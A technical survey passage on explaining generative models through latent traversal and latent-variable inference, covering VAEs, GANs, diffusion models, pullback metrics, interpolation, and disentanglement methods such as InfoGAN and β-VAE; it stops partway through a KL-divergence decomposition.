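# Latent-space traversal and latent-variable inference as explanations of generative models

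## Latent codes and what an explanation of a generative model has to show

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs, sentences or molecules, and produces new ones that resemble them. Many of these models turn a list of random numbers, called the *latent code*, into an output. The set of all possible codes is the *latent space*. The trained network is the same for every output, so any difference between two outputs must come from their codes. That makes the code an obvious place to look for what the model has learned.

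Researchers study the latent code in two ways. In *latent traversal*, they change the code step by step and observe how the output changes. In *latent-variable inference*, they start from an output and infer which code would produce it. The motive is partly practical. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the most widely used kind of image generator, names realistic outputs and "fine-grained and interpretable control" over how the model produces them as the two goals of the whole field.

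### The latent variable model

Doersch (2016), in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, explains latent variables with handwritten digits. Suppose a program has to draw a digit by choosing the brightness of every pixel. If the left half of the drawing is the left half of a 5, the right half cannot belong to a 0, but a program that chooses each pixel independently will keep producing such mismatches. It helps to choose the digit first and then the pixels to match. That first choice is a latent variable, called "latent" because someone who sees only the finished drawing has to infer it. A realistic program also has to choose the slant, stroke width and other features of style. These are correlated, since people who write fast tend to slant their digits more and leave a thinner line.

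In symbols, with x for the output and z for the code:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

p(z) is the *prior*, the distribution of codes before anyone has seen an output. It is usually a standard normal distribution, in which every coordinate varies independently around zero. p(x|z) is the distribution of outputs for a given code, and the network that computes it is the *decoder*. The integral adds up, over every possible code, how likely that code is under the prior times how likely it is to yield x. If the digit were the only hidden choice and all ten digits were equally likely, the integral would become a sum of ten terms, each one tenth times the probability of the drawing given that digit. The formula also gives a way to generate outputs. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the model as first sampling z from the prior and then sampling x from p(x|z).

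Inference needs another distribution, the *posterior* p(z|x), which gives the probability of each code once the output is known. For a vertical stroke with a small hook at the top, the posterior might put 0.6 on "1" and 0.4 on "7". By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals p(x|z) p(z) / p(x). Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, point out that when the decoder is a neural network, the integral for p(x) has no exact solution and no efficient estimate, which makes the posterior intractable too. The usual remedy is to train a second network, the *encoder*, to approximate the posterior.

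Nothing in the formula gives the individual coordinates of z a meaning. A small example from Doersch illustrates this. A point z is drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, a round blob centred on zero, and mapped to z/10 + z/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the distance of z from zero. The blob becomes a ring. Each point on the ring has the same angle as its z and lies 1 + ‖z‖/10 from the middle, so its angle and distance each depend on both coordinates of z. Changing only the first coordinate would generally move the point around the ring and in or out at the same time, which would reveal little about either property.

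A large decoder can do the same thing on a larger scale. Doersch suggests that its first layers may convert the random numbers into something like digit identity and slant, and its later layers may then draw the digit. In that case the meaningful factors are inside the network, and the coordinates of the code are mixtures of them. It takes special training or luck to get a *disentangled* code, in which each coordinate changes one factor.

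### What plays the part of the code in each kind of model

In *Generative Models*, Lu (2026) treats variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks as the two cornerstone families of latent variable models, and says that diffusion models power today's best systems. The term "code" refers to quite different things in these three kinds of model.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) follows the formula most literally. It generates a sample by drawing z from the prior and running the decoder once. Generation does not use the encoder, which is required for training. The code is usually short. For 28 × 28 images of digits (784 pixels), researchers often use five or ten numbers.

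A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) also starts from a random z, which its *generator* turns into an output in one pass. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Each z gives exactly one output, G(z). The model defines its distribution over outputs only implicitly, so one can sample from it but cannot write down p(x). The basic design also has no encoder, so anyone who wants the code of a particular image has to find it another way. That code may not be unique, because Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the generator can collapse many values of z onto the same output if the two networks are not kept synchronized during training.

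*Diffusion models* start with an array of pure noise and gradually remove the noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) established the standard version, in which a network predicts the noise in the current array, the sampler removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times. Training uses the reverse process, which adds noise to real images until nothing of them remains. This process takes the place of the encoder and has no learned parameters.

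Diffusion models are formally latent variable models, as Ho and colleagues call them, but their latents have the same dimensionality as the data. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, the starting noise consists of 196,608 numbers, each attached to one pixel in one colour channel, so there is little point in searching them one by one for "slant" or "age". Many image generators run diffusion on a compressed array and then expand the result, which makes the noise smaller than the final picture but still as large as the array that diffusion generates. The output also depends on all the fresh noise added along the way, not just on the starting noise. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) contrasts the VAE's single central latent variable with the diffusion model's whole trajectory of intermediate arrays.

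*Flow models* learn an invertible map between noise and data. The map is built either as a chain of invertible layers or, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes, by solving a differential equation that transforms one into the other. Because the map is invertible, every output has exactly one code, which can in principle be recovered by running the map backwards. But the code again needs as many numbers as the output, which makes it far too long to read. VAEs and GANs have short codes, but these are hard to recover.

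Autoregressive language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, feeding each token back in as input for the next. They do not start by sampling a single latent code, so researchers shift the network's internal activations instead.

### Explaining the model and explaining one output

The code has two roles, which *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) separates for the VAE. It describes the input and serves as a seed for the output. Traversal uses the code as a seed. It typically varies one coordinate in even steps, keeps the others fixed, and yields a claim such as "coordinate 3 controls the slant". This is a claim about the model, so it covers every digit the model might generate, including those nobody has looked at.

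Inference uses the description to make a claim about one output, such as "this particular 7 has the code (0.4, −1.1, 2.0, …)". That claim can be correct without revealing anything general. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) makes the same distinction for generative AI in general, between explanations that help with the output for an individual input and those that help with the model as a whole.

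In practice, explaining how a model represents a given photograph takes both methods. Inference finds the photograph's code, and traversal shows what the code's coordinates do. If the inferred code is wrong, the explanation of the photograph will be wrong even if the account of the coordinates is correct.

### Faithfulness, understanding and control

An explanation of either sort should be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does. *PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025), which presents a method for explaining generative models through examples, puts this first among its requirements. A traversal is faithful if the effect seen in a handful of pictures also appears from other starting codes. For inference, decoding the inferred code should at least reproduce the output in question.

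An inferred code needs to be checked both for whether it reproduces the output and for whether the model would be at all likely to sample it, because a code can pass one check and fail the other. Huang and colleagues trained a VAE only on 4,000 handwritten zeros, then fed it about 54,000 images of the digits 1 to 9 and some 2,000 further zeros. For some images, the encoder returned codes close to the prior, which the model would readily sample, but the decoder turned them into shapes resembling a 0 instead of reproducing the images. Looking only at the encoder's output would have missed this failure. Other images received codes that were improbable under the prior but decoded accurately.

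People also have to understand the explanation. A printout of every weight in the decoder is completely faithful but too detailed to help anyone, while "coordinate 3 is the slant" is easy to understand but may be false. Measuring understanding requires testing people. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, note that studies in this area generally treat understanding as the ability to use the explanation, most often to predict how the model will behave in a new case.

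Another criterion is *control*, which is whether someone who has the explanation can use it to get the output they want, preferably without changing everything else. Schneider argues that the need for control has grown because users of generative AI constantly adjust what it produces. In his view, early latent methods gave very limited ways to customise an output compared with text prompts. So for a model that accepts prompts, a latent direction has to offer some control that prompts do not.

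It would be convenient if these qualities came together. An experiment by Ross and colleagues shows that they need not. The outputs were curves of 64 points, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five numbers are the slope, the intercept, and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. One model used exactly this formula, so its code was disentangled by construction. Another was an ordinary autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without the VAE's prior) that learned its own five coordinates from the curves, and these were heavily entangled.

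In one task, participants saw a curve and judged whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using example curves for each level. This is a fairly standard test of understanding, and all the examples were genuine outputs of the model. Participants were right 81% of the time for the entangled autoencoder and 65% for the disentangled formula. In the other task, a separate group moved five sliders, one per coordinate, to turn one curve into another until the two agreed to 90%. They completed 34% of the attempts with the autoencoder and 83% with the formula. The entangled model was therefore at least as easy to understand by the first measure, even though people usually could not produce the curve they wanted with it.

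The first difference is weak evidence. Each task had only 15 participants, and the gap of 81% to 65% (p = 0.003) is not significant after Ross and colleagues' correction for running 435 statistical tests. On a second dataset, of simple shapes, the guessing task favoured the disentangled model, as one would expect. The evidence for a gap in the slider task is much stronger, because that gap remains significant after the correction and the shapes dataset gave a similar one, 15% against 75%.

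Ross and colleagues also offer a plausible explanation for the odd result. The autoencoder's example curves for "high" and "low" varied so little that participants could match them by eye, whereas in the formula, phases near zero and near 2π give almost the same curve. Participants in a small pilot who talked through their reasoning confirmed that they passed the test of understanding by matching pictures, without trying to work out what the coordinates meant.

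The slider task has its own loophole. The screen showed how closely the two curves agreed, so participants could match them without knowing what any slider did. One pilot participant working with the autoencoder gave up on setting the coordinates one after another and instead nudged whichever slider raised the agreement score.

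## How a latent traversal is made and read

Moving a slider in the curve-matching task was a way of doing a latent traversal by hand. To produce a traversal for publication, researchers choose a base code and one coordinate, set a range of values for that coordinate, hold the other coordinates fixed, decode each resulting code and compare the outputs. Figures usually show a row of pictures for each coordinate, and the reader looks along the row to see what changes.

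A latent traversal takes only a few lines of code, but each choice in the procedure can make a coordinate look more or less meaningful than it is.

### What each choice can hide

The base code often comes from a real example. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) runs a sample image through the encoder and then adjusts one number at a time, so its rows describe the surroundings of that image. *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022) draws the base code from the prior instead. An unsupervised model gives no way to request a particular class, so the experimenters kept drawing until they got a 9 or, for clothing images, a pair of trousers. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) sets every coordinate except the one being varied to zero. Zero is the mean of the prior, but the model would practically never sample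 a code near it. Codes drawn from the model's 32-dimensional standard normal prior have an average length of about 5.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

A traversal usually varies a latent coordinate from −3 to 3, which covers 99.7% of a standard normal distribution. The encoder's values for real images may span a much narrower range. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) reports VAE coordinates with a standard deviation far below 1, so it instead sets the limits at 1.5 times the smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* uses a wider range, −10 to 10, although the prior yields a value beyond ±5 less than once in a million draws. The decoder will produce an output for any code, but its training does not ensure that the output is sensible for such extreme values.

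Traversing a wider range can also change how a coordinate is interpreted. *The Transitive Information Theory* describes a model with separate codes for a digit's class and style. Moving one style coordinate changed the handwriting at first, but turned the digit into a different number at the end of the range. Someone who saw only the middle of the row would label the coordinate "style".

Some rows show no change. In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, the standard VAE's decoder largely ignored 30 of the 32 coordinates, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (2019) found that traversing coordinates with smaller variance changed the image less, and traversing those with the smallest variance barely changed it.

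Still, an unchanging row does not prove that the coordinate encodes nothing. *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels* (2024) studies a model that gives each object in a scene its own code. Its traversals shifted the same coordinate for all the objects together. If that coordinate encoded depth, all the objects would change depth together, so none would pass in front of another and the picture would stay the same. The model almost certainly encodes depth somewhere, but these traversals could not show which coordinate holds it.

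The choice of which rows to show also matters. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* shows only the six most sensitive of ten coordinates, for lack of space, and *Towards Evaluating Robustness* acknowledges that it shows some of the more meaningful traversals it could find. Both choices are reasonable, but they are likely to make a model look tidier than it is.

### The same coordinate from different base codes

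A small decoder shows why the base code matters so much. Suppose it turns two coordinates into three output values, say the brightness of three pixels:

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂)

If z₂ = 0, raising z₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output by (1, 0, 0), so z₁ seems to control only the first pixel. If z₂ = 3, the same step changes the output by (1, 0, 3), and most of the change is in the third pixel. If z₂ = −3, the third pixel gets darker instead of brighter. Each traversal correctly describes the effect of z₁ at its own base code, but not everywhere. Setting z₂ to zero is the worst choice here because the interaction between z₁ and z₂ disappears only there.

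Averaging over many base codes does not solve the problem. z₂ averages zero under the prior, so the average effect of the step is again (1, 0, 0), even though the third pixel almost always changes, by about 0.8 in either direction. One has to look at the spread of effects as well as the mean.

Interactions also make it harder to keep one property constant while changing another. At the code (1, 1), the third pixel equals 1. To brighten the first pixel while keeping the third at 1, the right direction at that point is (1, −1), which raises z₁ and lowers z₂ equally. After a step of size s in that direction, the third pixel is (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s². The error is only 0.01 at s = 0.1, but at s = 1 the pixel is black. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)* (2022) predicts this quadratic drift for straight traversals in GANs and reduces it by recomputing the direction along the way. The recomputed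 paths preserved identity better over long distances, for a similar amount of change in the image.

### Measuring a step by what it does to the output

Traversals move in equal steps of the code, but the output need not change equally at each step. To calculate how much it changes, one needs the *Jacobian* J, the table of rates at which each output value responds to each coordinate. For the small decoder it has three rows, one per pixel:

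J = [1, 0; 0, 1; z₂, z₁]

A tiny step dz in the code changes the output by J dz, and the squared length of that change is dzᵀJᵀJ dz. The matrix in the middle is the *pullback metric*, which *Geometric Autoencoders* (2023) introduces as a way to measure latent angles and distances as they would appear after decoding. Here it works out as:

JᵀJ = [1 + z₂², z₁z₂; z₁z₂, 1 + z₁²]

The top left entry gives the effect of moving z₁ alone. A unit step has length √(1 + z₂²) in the output, which is 1 when z₂ = 0 and about 3.16, the length of (1, 0, 3), when z₂ = 3. If both coordinates rise together, so that z₁ = z₂ = t, the output changes at a rate of √(2 + 4t²), or 1.4 at t = 0 and 6.2 at t = 3. A row of pictures along that diagonal would barely change near the middle and change rapidly towards the ends. This happens only because the decoder stretches some parts of the latent space more than others,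 but a reader could easily mistake it for a threshold in what the model has learned.

*Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) measures this stretching through the singular values of J, which give the stretch along a set of perpendicular directions. In the small decoder they are 1 and √(1 + z₁² + z₂²), and the direction of greatest stretch is (z₂, z₁). So the output changes most along z₁ at the code (0, 3) and along z₂ at (3, 0). Computing all the singular values takes too much computation for decoders of realistic size, so *Latent Diffusion Inversion* estimates only the largest few. If a coordinate has no effect on the decoder's output, its column in J is all zeros, and two codes that differ only in that coordinate are at distance zero.

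A more basic reason to measure distance this way is that the latent coordinates are not unique. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) points out that someone could relabel them, adjust the decoder to match, and get the same outputs. This would change the distances between codes but not between outputs. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) builds on this to show that lengths under the pullback metric are identifiable.

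The metric also changes which path counts as shortest. The length of a latent path is now the length of the curve that its decoded outputs trace, and a *geodesic* is a path that is shortest in this sense, at least locally. In the small decoder, the third pixel is black at both (3, 0) and (0, 3). On the straight line between these codes, it brightens to 2.25 at the midpoint and darkens again, and the decoded curve has length 6.47. Going along one axis to (0, 0) and then along the other is longer in latent space, but the third pixel stays black throughout and the decoded length is exactly 6. A path that cuts the corner near the origin has a decoded length of about 5.5. A shorter path therefore mostly avoids the bright third pixel seen on the straight line.

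Finding a geodesic for a real decoder requires a numerical search. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) trains a small neural network to represent the curve and minimises its length with the endpoints fixed. *Curveball Steering* (2026) splits the path into points and moves the interior ones by gradient descent to minimise the path's *energy*, the integral of the squared rate of change, which penalises uneven pacing as well as length. A minimum-energy path is a geodesic along which the output changes at a steady rate, which is roughly what a reader of a traversal would want.

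All of this depends on how one measures differences between outputs. Shifting a photograph sideways by two pixels changes many pixel values but hardly changes what people see. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) considers adding a second network that turns the image into more meaningful features, and multiplying its Jacobian by the generator's to measure distance in those features. With one such mapping, geodesics between handwritten digits passed through as few clusters of other digits as possible. But *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that features from a standard image classifier carry over its vulnerability to adversarial changes, tiny alterations people would not notice. A path that is short when measured in those features can then make little sense to a person.

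*Perceptual path length*, a score that became common with the StyleGAN family of image generators, uses the same idea to evaluate a whole model. One draws two codes, picks a random point on the path between them, takes a tiny step ε along the path, and measures the squared feature distance between the images before and after the step. Dividing by ε² and averaging over many pairs gives the score, which is an average energy (the squared rate at which the features change) rather than a length. A low score means that images change gently as the code moves, but several factors may still change at once, and a generator that ignored most of its code could get a very low score.

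### Interpolating between two codes

Interpolation is a traversal from one code to another. The simplest version is linear, (1 − t)z_a + t z_b, with t going from 0 to 1. For high-dimensional codes with a Gaussian prior, this path passes through codes with norms that the model hardly ever samples.

The squared length of a code is the sum of the squares of its D coordinates. Each square averages 1, so the sum is close to D and the length close to √D. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) found this in a VAE that encodes animal photographs as 1,024 numbers, where the squared lengths concentrated around 1,024. At the midpoint of two independent codes, each coordinate has a variance of only ½, so the midpoint's length is about √(D/2). In 100 dimensions, according to White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), the length falls from about 10 to about 7, more than four standard deviations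 below the expected value.

In 100 dimensions, samples from a normal distribution almost never land near zero, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume. The midpoint is closer to zero than either end, so the decoder is trained on almost no codes like it.

White's remedy is *spherical interpolation*, or slerp, which follows an arc instead of a straight line:

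slerp(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) z_a + sin(tθ) z_b] / sin θ

θ is the angle between the two codes. In high dimensions two random codes are nearly perpendicular, so the weights at the midpoint are about 0.71 each instead of 0.5, just enough to restore the length. White shows rows of GAN images with identical endpoints in which the linear version is weak in the centre and the spherical one is not. These are selected pictures without a measurement, but the arithmetic behind them is sound.

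Slerp passes through the same directions as the straight line and changes only the length of the codes and how fast it moves through them, so it will not fix an interpolation that goes wrong for another reason. It also matters less for codes with few coordinates. With ten coordinates, the average length falls from 3.1 at the endpoints to 2.2 at the midpoint of the straight line. That drop is about 1.3 standard deviations, so codes of that length are not unusual.

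Later work has found further limits to slerp. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that slerp preserves the distribution of codes only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. According to *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025), codes along the path can also have larger norms than both endpoints. *Revisiting Latent-Space Interpolation via a Quantitative Evaluation Framework* (2021) considers slerp alongside a simple alternative, which divides the linear mixture by √((1 − t)² + t²). This restores the variance exactly for independent Gaussian codes.

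*Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) stresses that a code of the right length may still not produce a realistic image. The code (10, 0, 0, …, 0) has a typical length for 100 dimensions, but the prior would practically never produce it. Traversals that push one coordinate far out and set the rest to zero use codes like this.

Slerp keeps the path among codes with lengths typical of samples from the prior, without regard to the decoder. A geodesic in the basic pullback metric keeps the output from changing more than necessary. Because that metric doesn't depend on the prior, the geodesic may well cut through the empty middle of the latent space, as the shorter path did in the small decoder.

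### Reading traversals of sentences

In a row of images, a reader can see a face turn or a digit tilt. Sentences do not change gradually, so the reader has to compare them another way, for instance by checking which parts stayed the same.

*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a VAE with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. The training sentences are short scientific explanations such as "animals require oxygen for survival". Zhang labels each word or phrase by its role. Here, "animals" is the actor and "require" is the predicate. With these labels, a reader can check whether the new sentence produced by a traversal has the same content in the same role.

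Zhang's basic traversal resamples one coordinate at a time instead of moving it in even steps. Starting from "an automobile is a kind of vehicle", it gives sentences such as "a car is a kind of vehicle" and "an automobile is a kind of object", but also "an airplane is used for carrying passengers". The new sentences usually keep some part of the original, but which part varies. Because the coordinate's values are random, the sentences are not ordered from low to high values.

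A guided version tries to change one chosen feature. To change "causes" to "means", Zhang trains a decision tree to distinguish the codes of sentences with each verb. The tree tests single coordinates against thresholds, for example whether coordinate 21 is below −0.035. Moving the coordinates across these thresholds one after another should carry a sentence from one group to the other. Of 100 sentences with "cause", 71% ended up with "mean". The method also changes other parts of the sentence. "Fire causes chemical change" became "fire means chemical change" at the eighth step, but the path passed through "smoke can cause harm to organisms" on the way and later continued to "fire is corrosive".

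Zhang attributes this to overlap between the clusters. Sentences with "is" are scattered widely across the latent space, so a path from "causes" to "means" can easily pass through them. The decision tree's accuracy roughly indicates the overlap: 0.87 for "causes" against "means", 0.95 for "water" against "something", and only 0.58 for conditional against simple sentences, where guessing would give about 0.5 on balanced data. Yet the printed traversal from a conditional sentence ("if something receives sunlight…") to simple ones looks quite convincing, and without the accuracy figure a reader would have no reason to trust it less than the others.

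The cluster plots also need to be read with care. Zhang used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. The groups did not separate well when Zhang plotted the original sentences, but they did after Zhang generated many neighbours of each sentence and kept those with the same content in the same role. Zhang takes this as evidence that the features are separate in the latent space. But adding many close neighbours around each point and discarding those that changed group would make the map look more clustered whether or not the features are separate. Zhang also concedes that the regions still overlap significantly.

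Interpolation results are similarly mixed. Between a sentence about a beach ball and one about an atom, the model generated sentences about a balloon, a magnet, a neutron and a proton, all in the form "a … is a kind of …". Between two sentences with different structures, it generated "1 in 6000 is equal to 27 in 10 years", which is unrelated to either.

### Reading traversals of gene expression

Biologists use VAEs to summarise the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. The decoded output is a long list of numbers. *MichiGAN*, which presents a generative model for such data, notes that people cannot judge these numbers by eye as they can an image, so it plots the traversed cells on a two-dimensional map of similar cells. The map shows how a cell's position changes during the traversal, but not which genes account for the change.

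Moinfar and Theis (2025) designed the decoder in *Unsupervised Deep Disentangled Representation of Single-Cell Omics with DRVI* to make this question easier to answer. According to scvi-tools' *DRVI* guide, the decoder splits the code into groups of coordinates, by default one per group, decodes each group separately and adds up their contributions to every gene. With one coordinate per group, no coordinate can multiply another's contribution the way z₁ and z₂ multiplied each other in the third pixel of the small decoder.

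The original traversal function in DRVI illustrates several of the choices above. It divides the range of each coordinate, from the lowest to the highest value observed in real cells, into 20 steps. At every step it uses 100 base codes, which are zero plus a little random noise. As a control, it decodes each base code with and without the step and subtracts one result from the other, which removes whatever the base code would have produced anyway. The base codes are much closer together than real cells are, because the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, while the coordinates with the strongest effects in the library's own example have standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9. A newer function with the same defaults of 20 steps and 100 samples has replaced this one.

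The base code still matters even though the contributions add up, because biologists usually measure relative change. A coordinate that adds 10 units to a gene's activity multiplies that activity by 11 if it starts at 1, but raises it by only 10% if it starts at 100. DRVI therefore calculates the smallest and largest possible effects on each gene and combines them into one score.

A tutorial by the scvi-tools library, *Disentangled representation learning with DRVI*, applies the model to 32,484 human immune cells with 2,000 genes and 128 latent coordinates. It scores the positive and negative directions of each coordinate separately, and leaves coordinates that hardly affect the output ("vanished" ones) out of its plots. It also offers a second score, which averages a coordinate's effect over the observed cells without any traversal. These are the results for four genes in the negative directions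 of the third and fourth strongest coordinates, DR 3 and DR 4:

| Gene | DR 3−, traversal | DR 3−, observed cells | DR 4−, traversal | DR 4−, observed cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGFBP2 | 4.49 | 6.90 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| GNLY | 2.22 | 5.98 | 0.002 | 1.90 |
| TCL1A | 0.0008 | 2.11 | 1.26 | 7.24 |
| CD79A | 0.0003 | 1.75 | 0.86 | 6.24 |

The two directions have almost nothing in common by traversal score. GNLY encodes a toxic protein that killer cells release, and CD79A encodes part of the receptor on B cells, so a biologist would probably read DR 3− as a killer-cell programme and DR 4− as a B-cell programme. Those names were not given to the model and come from outside knowledge about the genes.

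The scores from observed cells are on a different scale. They rank the same two genes highest in each direction, but the division is much less clean. The tutorial explains that the traversal score is higher for genes specific to one coordinate, while the average over cells also counts genes that many coordinates affect. DR 1 has the largest overall effect on the output of any coordinate, but none of the first ten genes listed in its negative direction has a traversal score above 0.013. All ten score about 2 or more over the observed cells. A researcher looking for a gene programme to name would pass over DR 1 if they went by the traversal scores for these genes.

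## Training a model so that each coordinate carries one factor

DRVI makes its coordinates easier to interpret by restricting the decoder. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers working on images mostly left the networks as they were and changed the training objective to encourage each coordinate to carry a single factor of variation. The best-known of these methods are InfoGAN, β-VAE and β-TCVAE. They are now mainly of historical interest, though recent papers still use them for comparison.

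### InfoGAN

An ordinary GAN can use its random input in any way that produces good images. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) splits the input into noise z, which may stay uninterpretable, and a few structured variables c, which are meant to carry the meaningful factors. For handwritten digits, c had one variable with ten categories and two continuous variables between −1 and 1, and z had 62 variables.

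The generator could simply ignore c. InfoGAN therefore rewards high *mutual information* between c and the generated image x = G(z, c), which is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about c:

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c|x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The generator minimises the usual GAN loss minus λ times the mutual information, where λ sets the strength of the reward.

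Calculating this term exactly requires the posterior of c given the image, which a GAN doesn't provide. InfoGAN trains an auxiliary network, Q, to estimate it. Q receives a generated image and outputs a probability distribution over c, which gives a lower bound:

I(c; x) ≥ E[log Q(c|x)] + H(c)

To estimate the expectation E, one samples c and z, generates an image from them, and takes the logarithm of the probability that Q assigns to that c. The bound falls short of the true value by the average *KL divergence* between the true posterior and Q's estimate. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they match, so the bound tightens as Q improves.

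For ten equally likely categories, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If Q always identifies the category with certainty, the logarithm is 0 and the bound reaches its maximum of 2.30. If Q spreads its probability evenly, the logarithm is −2.30 and the bound is 0. On handwritten digits the bound quickly reached about 2.30, while the same Q attached to an ordinary GAN recovered little information about the category. The ten categories mostly corresponded to the ten digits, and matching each category to a digit gave a classifier with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels.

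But the mutual-information term only rewards a generator for making c recoverable, not for making each variable control one property. A generator that mixed the two continuous variables in some invertible way before drawing the digit would preserve exactly as much information about them. If the variables end up controlling rotation and width, as they did here, something else must be responsible, such as the architecture, the form of Q or luck.

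### Faces, chairs and the best of five runs

For rendered 3D faces, Chen, Duan and colleagues used five continuous variables and showed traversals of four factors: the head's horizontal angle, its elevation, the direction of the light, and the width of the face. The dataset has no label for width, so a supervised method could not have learned it. For chairs, they showed one variable that rotates the chair and another that changes its width, and noted that the rotation variable works differently for different types of chair.

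According to the captions, the researchers trained five times for each factor from random starting points and showed the result that looked most like those of DC-IGN, an earlier model that had needed supervision. This is a sensible way to line up two sets of images, but the rows show only that InfoGAN can learn these factors, not how often it does. If a run had only a one in five chance of producing a clean factor, the best of five runs would still be clean 67% of the time. The selection also adds supervision at the end, because someone has to know what a good rotation looks like to choose it.

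Another problem, shown in the appendix, is that most of the displayed factors had their own training settings. Head angle, elevation and lighting each came from a different configuration, and only face width shared a network with lighting. Chair rotation and chair width came from separate models, each with one continuous variable, whose weight was 10 for rotation and 0.05 for width. The chair rows therefore don't show a single model that separates rotation from width, though readers would naturally assume this from seeing them side by side.

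### β-VAE

A VAE already has a term in its objective that limits what the code can carry. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's estimate of the posterior. The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction, and the divergence charges for moving the code's distribution away from the prior. For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the charge is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, in which case the coordinate tells the decoder nothing. A coordinate with μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 for some image costs 2.9 nats.

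In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiply the divergence by a number β greater than 1. At β = 4, the same coordinate adds 11.7 nats to the loss and has to improve the reconstruction by at least that much to be worth using. They used β = 5 for chairs, 20 for faces and 250 for celebrity photographs. The best value depends on the dataset and architecture, so they recommend finding it with labelled factors or by looking at traversals.

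The traversals look cleaner than those of a standard VAE, in which the chair's width changed together with its rotation and leg style. Still, a coordinate can produce a smooth row of images while changing more than one factor. One of the coordinates that Higgins and colleagues present as a discovery on the celebrity photographs changes age and gender together, turning an elderly man into a younger woman.

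*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) suggests why a heavier penalty lines coordinates up with factors. When the code can carry little information, the encoder's estimates for different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong one. This adds little error when the images are similar, so similar images end up with nearby codes. On pictures of a single blob in varying positions, a standard VAE spread the two position factors over four coordinates, and its traversals contained sudden jumps and images with two blobs. With β = 150, the model used two coordinates and the blob moved smoothly.

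That explains smoothness but not alignment, because rotated axes would be just as smooth. Burgess and colleagues suggest that factors align with coordinates because some help reconstruction more than others. More useful factors should be encoded more precisely, and the encoder can only set precision one coordinate at a time, so it's best to give factors of different usefulness their own coordinates.

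They tested part of this with a model that received the true factors of simple drawn shapes and learned how precisely to transmit each one. Below 5 nats of capacity, it transmitted only position. It added size at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation at higher capacities. This supports the claim that factors differ in usefulness, but the model received the factors already separated, so the test couldn't show that differences in usefulness cause a model to separate them. Horizontal and vertical position also received equal shares of the early capacity, so this argument alone doesn't explain why β-VAE, in a later experiment, gave each its own coordinate instead of encoding position along the diagonals.

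A high β makes reconstructions less detailed. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), a precursor of β-VAE, found that disentanglement first rises with β and then falls, and that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how disentangled a code is. Burgess and colleagues reduced the loss of detail by replacing the fixed β with a target capacity, which they raised from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The reconstructions of coloured shapes became hard to tell from the originals by eye, and the factors remained separate.

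### Splitting the divergence into three parts

β-VAE penalises the whole divergence, although only some of it has to do with keeping factors apart. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split its average over the training images into three parts. Write n for the index of a training image and q(z) for the distribution of codes obtained by picking a training image at random and sampling from the encoder. With a prior whose coordinates are independent,

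average KL(q(z|xₙ) ‖ p(z)) = I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The *index-code mutual information*, I(z; n), measures how well the code identifies the image it came from. Penalising it harms reconstruction because, if it fell to zero, every image would have the same distribution of codes and the decoder would have to guess which image to reconstruct. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes that β-VAE may discard information the code needs because it penalises this term too.

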